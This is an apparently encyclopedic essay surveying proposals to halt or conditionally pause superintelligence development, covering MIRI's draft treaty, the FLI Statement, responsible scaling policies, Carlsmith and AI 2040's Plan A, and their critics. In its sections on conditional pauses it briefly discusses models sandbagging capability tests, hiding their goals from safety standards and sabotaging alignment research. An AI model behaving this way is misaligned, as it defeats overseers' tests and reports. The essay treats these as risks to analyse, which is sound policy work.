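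They acknowledge that the plan is hard to implement, slows the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". They rate the remaining risks of losing control, misuse and war as low, but the risk of locking in bad conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. They mostly leave open what people should do during the moratorium, although they suggest a slow international research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and research into raising human intelligence.

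### The draft agreement and the book

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft of an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would impose such a halt. The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Type of training | Amount of computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
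| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. The prohibition would apply well below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models.

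Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The reason for this limit is speed. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so a secret run at the prohibited level would take a long time:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

It would take four years at half of peak speed. The same chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the middle tier would be much easier to evade.

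Limits on computation would also weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed about 240 times as much computation at the start. They would therefore also ban research that advances general-purpose AI, although they consider restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Governments would interview researchers, offer asylum to whistleblowers and inspect suspected sites within 24 hours of a joint decision by the United States and China. Enforcement would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, and cyberattacks and military strikes would be a last resort.

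The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting it open to debate, but suggest four:

- an alignment research field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

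The United States and China must both agree to any amendment, so either could prevent the other from ending the halt. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year.

A worst-case requirement lets developers continue up to its threshold, while the draft agreement requires them to stop first. A good safety case for one model would not entitle its developer to exceed the agreement's limit. Once in force, the agreement is an unconditional pause, and assurance matters only for ending it.

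The draft grew out of work on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's website carried an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If they are right, no sound safety case for superintelligence is possible with current techniques, and an assurance requirement would have the same effect as a ban. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this claim, because they think a 10% chance of extinction would justify the same agreement.

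Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty "shutting A.I. down", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He and Soares are much less certain about how to achieve a shutdown. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book, they say they are not experts in international law and offer their measures as "first-draft ideas".

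### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched a much shorter proposal in October 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people later signed the statement, and a year later members of Congress introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

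Russell, who also signed, described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition, since a developer could continue if scientists agreed that it was safe. It doesn't fit the second, because a developer could convince every scientist and still have to stop if the public objected. *The perpetual technological cage*, by another signatory, defends the second condition as a matter of fairness, because without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

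The institute published a poll with the Statement. A polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both the "enormous benefits" that proponents expect and the "extreme risks" that critics fear. The institute reported these results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

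| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it | 64% |
| Support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Support slow, heavily regulated development | 73% |
| Want development as quickly as possible | 5% |

The 64% in the first result combines two groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so only about 34% chose a halt that could end, as the Statement's would. When the institute announced the Statement, it presented the whole 64% as people who would wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe.

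Respondents could also support several policies at once. Regulation "like software" was more popular than an immediate pause, and it is hard to see how a government could do both. The poll is good evidence that Americans disliked how companies were developing AI in 2025, but weaker evidence that they preferred a halt over strict regulation. Results for people familiar with AI were mixed. Among those who did best on questions about what AI could already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never developed, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

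### Where supporters of a halt disagree

They disagree first about when to stop. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that governments should shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power anyone may use, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposed a moratorium above a fixed amount of computation. The Statement would allow companies to continue until they were developing superintelligence.

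A later halt preserves more of AI's benefits and can attract people who would never support shutting down today's companies, but it requires someone to recognise the last safe step. Scher and colleagues think nobody can, because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Their draft therefore also prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Barnett and Scher warn that "humanity loses" if governments use the Off Switch too late, but they would build it now and leave the question of when to use it to further research.

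Supporters also disagree about whether they want a ban or a moratorium. MIRI's researchers write about eventually developing advanced AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz reads the Statement similarly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The poll shows that some of the public would go further.

The choice of exit condition affects how long a halt lasts and how much safety it provides. Scientists could reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe on evidence that falls short of worst-case assurance. A record of solved alignment problems could also fall short, because researchers would build it on weaker systems, which might not show whether their methods work on a system that can hide its goals. Requiring public consent in addition to scientific consensus adds a democratic check, but it can only lengthen the halt, which would last until both conditions were met.

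### Whether such a halt would ever end

Critics object that if no evidence could satisfy the exit condition, the requirement is a permanent ban, and supporters should have to defend it as one. A simple calculation shows how much of this objection supporters can answer by appealing to irreversible harm.

Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and research during a halt halves that risk every ten years. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by about 0.67 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a year's delay loses less than 0.67% of what extinction would destroy. If each year of delay loses 0.1%, the halt should last about 27 years and end with a remaining risk of about 1.5%. A rule that required the risk to fall below 1 in 10,000 would extend the halt to about 100 years. If research made no progress at all, waiting would achieve nothing, and people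 would have to choose between taking the 10% risk and giving up the technology.

These figures are invented, and people disagree widely about how much harm a delay would do. About 0.75% of the people alive today die each year. Someone who counts only those people and expects superintelligence to end disease and ageing might not accept even a one-year delay on these assumptions. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations might consider the harm from a one-year delay negligible. On either view, the calculation justifies waiting only while the delay reduces risk fast enough, so a strict exit condition needs a separate defence.

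California's 1976 nuclear law is an example of a halt with a demanding exit condition. It barred new plants until the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). This conditional rule passed even though voters rejected an outright ban on new plants that same year, as the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* recounts.

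The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 after the utility PG&E challenged it. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the court left decisions about nuclear safety to the federal government but allowed states to make economic ones, and the lack of a disposal site made the costs of nuclear power uncertain.

Fifty years later, the state's Energy Commission has still not found that anyone has demonstrated such a technology. Congress selected Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site, and the federal government was due to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, but technical, legal and managerial problems have delayed the programme. In June 2026, two California members of Congress were still pressing their colleagues for a solution (E&E News, *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste*).

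The law did not stop companies from finishing the reactors already under construction, and Diablo Canyon still supplies just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state. But the Independent Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the law a "de facto ban" on new nuclear power.

Legislators have repeatedly tried to weaken California's nuclear moratorium. The Sierra Club, which supports the law, counts half a dozen failed bills in twenty years. Another bill, introduced in February 2026, would have allowed reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). The version the governor signed in September only provided for an assessment of nuclear power. GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026) records that the final vote in the Assembly was 71 to 1. The bill's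 author had complained that state agencies left nuclear power out of their energy models because of the moratorium, so a halt can also discourage people from studying its drawbacks.

The comparison supports the critics in two respects. A halt that its drafters present as temporary can last for generations, and the companies it stops may have no way to meet the condition themselves. An AI company could not produce a scientific consensus or public consent on its own, just as PG&E could not open a national waste repository. MIRI's proposed halt would also be harder to end, because the United States and China would both have to agree, whereas California's legislature can repeal its law on its own.

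The cases differ in other respects. California stopped construction in only one state, so engineers elsewhere could keep building reactors and working on waste disposal. A global AI halt would remove that outside source of progress, but it would also give every AI company a reason to help meet the condition, since none could build elsewhere. Congress had already chosen a waste site, so the remaining problems were partly political and managerial, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. The harms differ most, because people can monitor badly stored waste and move it later, but they could not undo the extinction that MIRI's researchers fear.

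Halts can also end without anyone meeting the condition. The American Nuclear Society reported that West Virginia repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2022, although the country still had no permanent waste site. This may reassure critics who fear an endless halt, but it is a danger for advocates, because the political mood could change and end an AI halt while alignment remained unsolved.

Defenders of California's law reply that its survival shows it is working. Spent fuel remains at San Onofre and Humboldt Bay with no permanent disposal plan, as Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* reports, so the reason for the law still holds. MIRI's researchers likewise argue that a halt on AI should continue for as long as the danger does. Scher and colleagues add that their agreement provides for a review every three years, and that leaders could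 end a long halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough. They also concede that a halt may end too soon, because leaders who suspected a rival of secretly building superintelligence might have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

This reply answers the objection that the halt has no purpose after the first few decades, but it implies that the halt could be permanent, because if nobody ever gains justified confidence that superintelligence would be safe, nobody should ever build it. Barnett and Scher come close to accepting this when they allow for a halt lasting centuries, and 30% of people polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted a permanent ban from the start.

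## The view that a pause should be conditional and come later

MIRI's researchers would stop developers before a dangerous capability appears. Others who fear the same outcome would let developers continue for now, provided they commit in advance to stop at a capability threshold unless they can show that going further is safe. METR described this conditional pause in September 2023. Its supporters expect it to attract more support than an immediate halt would. They also expect a later pause to be more useful, because researchers would have more capable models to study and work with.

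### The bargain of 2023

Evan Hubinger gave the position its slogan in October 2023 with *RSPs are pauses done right*, where RSP stands for responsible scaling policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for policies that contain it. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, had helped draft its RSP, and had earlier spent three years at MIRI.

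Hubinger thought that with careful engineering, researchers could already run reliable capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried. Nobody yet had reliable tests of what a model would choose to do, so he wanted policies to leave the safety condition for the most dangerous models explicitly blank. Researchers would fill it in once they had a test of whether a developer understood its model well enough to rule out deception. A developer whose models became that dangerous before it could pass such a test would have to stop scaling and move resources into interpretability.

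Hubinger was thus deliberately proposing a de facto pause. He thought an RSP with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet" was the best route even for people who wanted a full stop. His political argument was that companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already have.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supported the same policy, although he would have preferred a stricter one. In *We're Not Ready*, he estimated a 10% to 90% chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world if people built advanced AI soon on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately and might spend decades either paused or taking small steps between pauses. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

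But Karnofsky knew that most people did not share his views. Some thought the danger was far-fetched. Others thought it was real but manageable, partly because more advanced models would help with alignment research. Still others thought it mattered less than keeping the United States ahead of its rivals. Like METR, he believed all of them could accept a rule that stops development only when a model turns out to be dangerous.

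The bargain works because people who sign the same rule expect different delays from it. Suppose the rule would impose a 24-month halt if a model crossed the threshold without adequate protections. A sceptic who thinks there is a 5% chance of this happening expects to lose about five weeks of development on average, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% expects to lose almost 22 months. With an immediate 24-month pause, the sceptic would lose the full two years.

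People who support a conditional pause may still disagree about what would end it. A sceptic might accept a strict threshold only because they expect developers to meet the safety condition easily. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, since people could revise the conditions later. This makes agreement easier to reach but postpones the argument about how much assurance of safety to require.

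Another 2023 essay, *Aim for conditional pauses*, compared the two kinds of pause most directly. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the debate, credits the essay to the pseudonymous AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab. The researcher argued that clearer evidence of danger would make governments willing to pause for longer, and that a conditional rule is easier to introduce because nobody has to give up something they already do. The main technical argument was that safety researchers would achieve more with access to powerful models.

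### Whether safety research needs more capable models

How much a pause achieves depends on how fast safety research goes as well as on how long the pause lasts:

progress during the pause = research speed × length of the pause

If an early pause would last six years and a late pause would last two, the late pause achieves more only if researchers work more than three times as fast with the later models. If the later models also need twice as much safety work, researchers must work more than six times as fast. These numbers are invented, but they show that "research goes better with stronger models" is not enough to justify waiting.

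Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause altogether, argues from the field's history in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work did little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Once researchers had language models to study, they soon learned to turn them into helpful assistants by training them on human feedback. Belrose thinks that the difference arose because researchers need to try a method, see how it fails and try again, and that a pause would interrupt this cycle.

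The history suggests that researchers need a capable model to experiment on, but it doesn't show that they always need a more capable one, so it supports a narrower conclusion than Belrose draws. Researchers in the 2010s had no capable language models, whereas after a halt in 2026 they would still have models that can do hours of specialist work. The field was also much smaller in the 2010s, so the lack of capable models may not be the only reason it achieved little. And in 2023 Karnofsky thought that researchers could already learn a "huge amount" about alignment from the best models then available.

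More recent research partly supports both sides. Nobody could have studied evaluation awareness in a model too weak to notice a test, so some problems do appear only as models improve. But Heidari and colleagues studied it in models whose internals outsiders can inspect, without needing the newest commercial systems. A pause would probably leave researchers with years of useful work on the problems they had already found, but it would keep them from finding problems that only stronger models have.

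The best argument for waiting is that later models could do alignment research. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and slow, and sees automated alignment research as the main use of any time a pause provides. If thousands of copies of a model can do competent research, a threefold increase in speed looks modest. But a model able to do that work is also better able to sabotage it, so a developer needs some assurance about the model before relying on its results. Waiting for better models helps only while people can still check their work or have other good reasons to trust it.

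A halt on training also need not stop automated research, because researchers could keep using existing models. Carlsmith notes that the rules would have to give them enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable AIs. A total shutdown would give up the benefits of automated research.

### The danger of stopping too late

A late threshold leaves less room for error, because a model can become more capable between tests. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at half the dangerous level of some ability, and that ability doubles every six months. The model would then become dangerous six months after crossing the threshold. If the developer tests every three months and takes a month to analyse the results, it might have only two months left when it learns that the model has crossed the threshold. If the ability doubles every three months instead, the developer might not find out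 until a month after the model has become dangerous.

Early policies included some protection against this. According to a commenter who had helped draft the tests for Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model needed to succeed only 10% of the time to pass a task, and testers were to spend about $1,000 of computing on each task. Both choices make a test more likely to give an early warning. But the commenter also listed possible criticisms worth hearing, including that fourfold increases in effective computation between tests were too large and could let a model go well past the intended limit. A model might also deliberately underperform, which would invalidate Hubinger's assumption that capability tests are the reliable kind.

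If developers do stop in time, they still have to prevent others from overtaking them. Carlsmith uses much the same rate of algorithmic progress as Scher and colleagues, with the computation needed halving about every eight months. A rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could therefore catch up with a paused leader after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

With a hundredth of the leader's computing power, it would need about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, and they would have less computing power. Automated research might instead speed it up.

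Supporters and opponents of a later pause can both use this estimate. If a pause can last only a few years, it seems best to take it when researchers have the most useful models. Supporters of what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause" want the leading companies to use their lead over rivals to work on safety at a well-chosen time, which a single company could do alone. But if the leader stops just before its models become dangerous, a rival that catches up will be equally close to building dangerous ones. Stopping earlier leaves a wider margin and may slow the algorithmic progress that narrows it.

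### How reliable the safety standard must be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped refine the idea of RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that if protections did not improve, the question would be "when rather than if" developers should pause. He estimated that very good RSPs, implemented effectively, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He thought a lasting global pause that included computing hardware would cut it further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger.

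A commenter found the tenfold figure "wild". Even if the tests worked almost perfectly, the commenter expected them to produce a pause of at most a few years, and doubted that this would help much if alignment was very hard. Christiano replied that good RSPs would then require a much longer pause, and that he was assuming international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. The discussion under the post produced these figures:

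| Question | Christiano | The commenter |
|---|---|---|
| How much would very good RSPs reduce the risk? | About tenfold | About 1.25-fold, up from an earlier 1.15-fold |
| How much of the risk would a thousandfold increase in safety effort remove? | Strongly disagreed that it would remove little | About 5%, later revised to perhaps 20% |
| What share of truly unsafe systems must the standard identify? | More than 90% | 90% is too low |
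| If nobody solves the problem, could the world hold off for many years? | Perhaps a 50% chance | Countries might refuse to join or might pull out |

The commenter's revised answers are consistent, since removing 20% of a risk is the same as reducing it 1.25-fold. If the initial risk were 60%, Christiano's estimate would lower it to 6% and the commenter's to 48%. The commenter had also forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew that forecast in March 2026. The commenter thought they and Christiano disagreed most about how much a great deal of extra effort and time would help, which depends on how hard alignment is.

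Christiano did not think that a regulator needed to classify every system correctly. It needed a standard that would return a verdict of "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system really was unsafe. That sounds strict, but the remaining errors can accumulate while developers keep trying to get approval. Suppose they submit ten unsafe systems during a pause, and the regulator wrongly approves each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is

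1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To keep that chance below 10%, the regulator would have to lower its error rate to about 1% per system.

As with monitors, the errors would probably not be independent, so 65% is only a rough guide. Christiano also expected that after years of experience with dangerous models, a developer who claimed that it alone had solved safety would face extreme scrutiny. But a model that hides its goals well is likely to pass a 90% standard, so the standard falls short of worst-case assurance. The commenter pointed out that the higher the required percentage, the longer the pause has to last.

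### Carlsmith's case for brakes

In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning giving people the option to stop if the evidence shows that safety requires it. He prefers something like a responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which restraints continue to apply at each new level of capability, developers have a realistic way to satisfy them, and whoever makes the decision keeps weighing the costs and benefits of moving on. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and then the race resumes unchanged.

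This leads him to criticise advocates who would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Delay prolongs civilisation's exposure to dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and it postpones a safe superintelligence that might prevent many deaths. Using rough figures for those risks, Carlsmith estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

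Carlsmith also discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts only the interests of people alive today and supports a delay of at most a few years. Bostrom's conclusion holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because it depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and accepts longer delays, but by the same logic a halt could rightly end while considerable risk remained, which a worst-case requirement would not allow. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning should therefore want a regulator that can relax the standard once safety progress slows.

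Carlsmith is less worried than many critics that rivals would inevitably defect. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% risk if its rival does, but only a 10% risk if both go slowly. Racing cuts the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival races, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival goes slowly. Each country therefore has reason to go slowly as long as it expects the other to do the same. The example assumes that both governments believe the risk figures. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't take the danger seriously may race whatever its rival does.

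Restarting development under an international agreement may be harder than stopping it. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that keeps the company's methods secret from competitors. An international regulator would probably employ people from rival states, so the leading country would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps into covert projects. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. He thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years, but he worries that the measures needed to do so would concentrate power or help authoritarian states catch up.

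### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do, a course it calls Plan A. In the scenario, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

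Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what it was doing. They report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

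In the scenario reviewed in *Plan A by AI 2040*, development would continue until about 2035, when AI matched top human experts at almost all tasks. Further increases in cognitive ability would then pause almost entirely. Until then, companies would have to make solid safety cases, relying mainly on controls that should work even if a model has bad goals. The hope is that these cases will remain sound until AI reaches roughly the level of top experts, and that AI systems doing research at that level will help solve alignment within a couple of years. The pause would last longer if alignment took longer, and countries would have to pause at a lower level of capability if the safety cases failed sooner.

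Plan A therefore addresses the danger of a late threshold by letting the safety cases determine where development stops. The expert level is a forecast of how far developers can go by relying on control. AISI's sandbox tests suggest that this forecast may be optimistic, although real controls could be much stronger than those sandboxes. But if monitoring keeps getting harder as models improve, a regulator that applied the rule honestly might have to stop development years before 2035.

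*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also discusses Plan S, a much longer and more complete halt, and gives two main objections to it. Such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, after which the race might resume in worse circumstances. And the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that a covert project would build superintelligence. Even so, in the discussion of the scenario, Kokotajlo called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

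Part of that discussion concerned secrecy, the problem that troubles Carlsmith. Under Plan A, companies would disclose their research openly, so there would be no worry about an inspector leaking it. One critic objected that openness would help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which no limit on data centres would cover. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Openness makes a safety case easier to check, but if algorithms improve quickly, it could also leave less time to make one.

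Nobody involved presents Plan A as safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt development for a 10% chance of extinction, so by their standard Plan A still goes ahead too soon. Its defenders answer that every alternative is worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that Kokotajlo sees it as a minimum standard, and that he thinks anyone with a different policy should explain where it leads and whether the result is at least as good.

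### Commitments that their authors can rewrite

Critics of the conditional pause have long said that a company's promise to stop is worth little if the company can change it. Anthropic could change its 2023 policy as long as its board approved and it published the change. Christiano considered this much better than nothing, because it ensured that any change would be deliberate, but he wanted effective independent oversight.

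The most important part of that policy was also unfinished. Anthropic had set requirements for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which covers models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but not for ASL-4, the next level. It promised to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3, and suggested that the requirements would include an affirmative case for safety, which Christiano expected to need "novel science". Leaving the standard open was honest, since nobody knew how to write a good one, but it also let Anthropic write the standard later, when it would know better what it could meet.

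In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's essay noted that Anthropic still had not added ASL-4 requirements about a year and a half after publishing its policy. The commenter thought voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make companies pause until they were reasonably safe, and that Hubinger's slogan "could be roughly right" only for RSPs backed by regulation, preferably international. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step in his plan. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which fits the commenter's prediction.

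Hubinger's own political argument helps explain why such promises are hard to keep. Companies agree to future limits because they give up possible future value more easily than present value. But by the time a model reaches the threshold, that value is no longer in the future. The company has a product almost ready to sell, investors who expect revenue from it and rivals close behind. Its preference for present value is then a reason to expect it to back out, unless someone else can hold it to the agreement.

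Regulation would take the decision away from the developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes checkpoints at which a project must present an affirmative safety case before moving to the next stage. A board of technical experts could refuse permission, using authority granted by Congress. Congress could still change the law, but only publicly, and the developer could not change it alone. This answers the objection to voluntary promises without requiring an immediate halt. Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all wanted governments to act.

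No legal arrangement can make the standard both permanent and adjustable. Carlsmith wants regulators to be able to relax it if unapproved projects are catching up, because a rule that stops only the most careful developers could increase the danger. But a company that wanted to escape the rule would cite the same projects as a reason to relax it. Under Plan A, either government could also change its own rules, but the other could see the change and respond.

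## The view that the requirement is unworkable

Some critics reject a worst-case requirement whether it takes effect now or at a later threshold, but they agree on little else. Some think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while others take the danger seriously but expect the rule to do nothing about it or make it worse.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the danger is small. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* records his debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01% if governments add no further regulation. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI had no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which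 approves medicines.

Their estimates are so far apart that they would disagree about a halt even if everyone obeyed it. A 0.01% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If faster AI progress would save a million lives a year, a halt that removed the whole risk would, after about ten months, have caused more deaths than it prevented. If the chance were 10%, that would take 800 years. The figure of a million is invented and the calculation counts only people alive today, but it shows why a reply to Ball has to address the size of the risk.

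In *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critic of Ball says that Ball refutes the idea that superintelligence could do anything at all, but that an AI would only need to be better than people to wipe them out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system that lacked common sense would fail early. A deceptive system might not, but they consider deception an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor counts against this. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will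 spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, organisations will have less time for the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The other critics already accept that AI is dangerous, so more evidence of danger would not change their minds. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, argues that because AI is so unlike earlier technologies, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. To answer this argument, supporters of the requirement have to show that it would bind those adversaries too.

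### Proof of a negative

Ball argues that regulators don't usually ask companies to prove a negative. Nobody can prove that a plane won't crash, so aviation regulators ask for positive statements about its parts, for example that the metal in a turbine meets a certain standard. He doubts that anyone can write equivalent statements for a system that can do almost anything. He also thinks developers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, so a ban could prevent the research needed to lift it.

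According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement and had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

The usual reply is that proof isn't necessary. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would ask developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. Tegmark's model is nuclear power. He says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 per year before it may start building a reactor, and it can choose any design that meets the limit.

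Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown because they know how often valves and pumps fail and can model how the failures combine. An AI regulator could not simply copy the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 400 reactors, that limit allows about one meltdown every 25 years. Applied to human extinction, it allows a chance of about 1% per century.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such number would mean much. A well-grounded probability comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Forecasters have neither for AI catastrophe, so they offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Ball's and Tegmark's estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, although they were answering slightly different questions. Tegmark has tried to calculate a figure. He and three MIT students modelled a popular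 proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which AI systems help people oversee more capable ones, and found that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Others can check that calculation, but it depends on a model of a system nobody has built.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect experts to keep disagreeing. If they are right, the Statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" might never be met. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

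These are good arguments against writing a precise limit into law today, but they do not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the question. Someone who favours a halt could accept the comparison and say that developers should wait for the measurements. But AI researchers may have to build something dangerous to find out how dangerous it is, whereas measuring the asteroid did not make a collision more likely.

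Ball also worries that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and that the definition might cover a system that had solved most of mathematics and could outperform any lawyer or programmer but posed no threat to anyone. Tegmark would avoid the problem by listing unacceptable harms and requiring companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball replied that the list would grow. He would worry about a panel of unions and other interest groups that could reject a useful model because it threatened jobs. If the Supreme Court instead had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would still oppose the law but wouldn't worry about the outcome.

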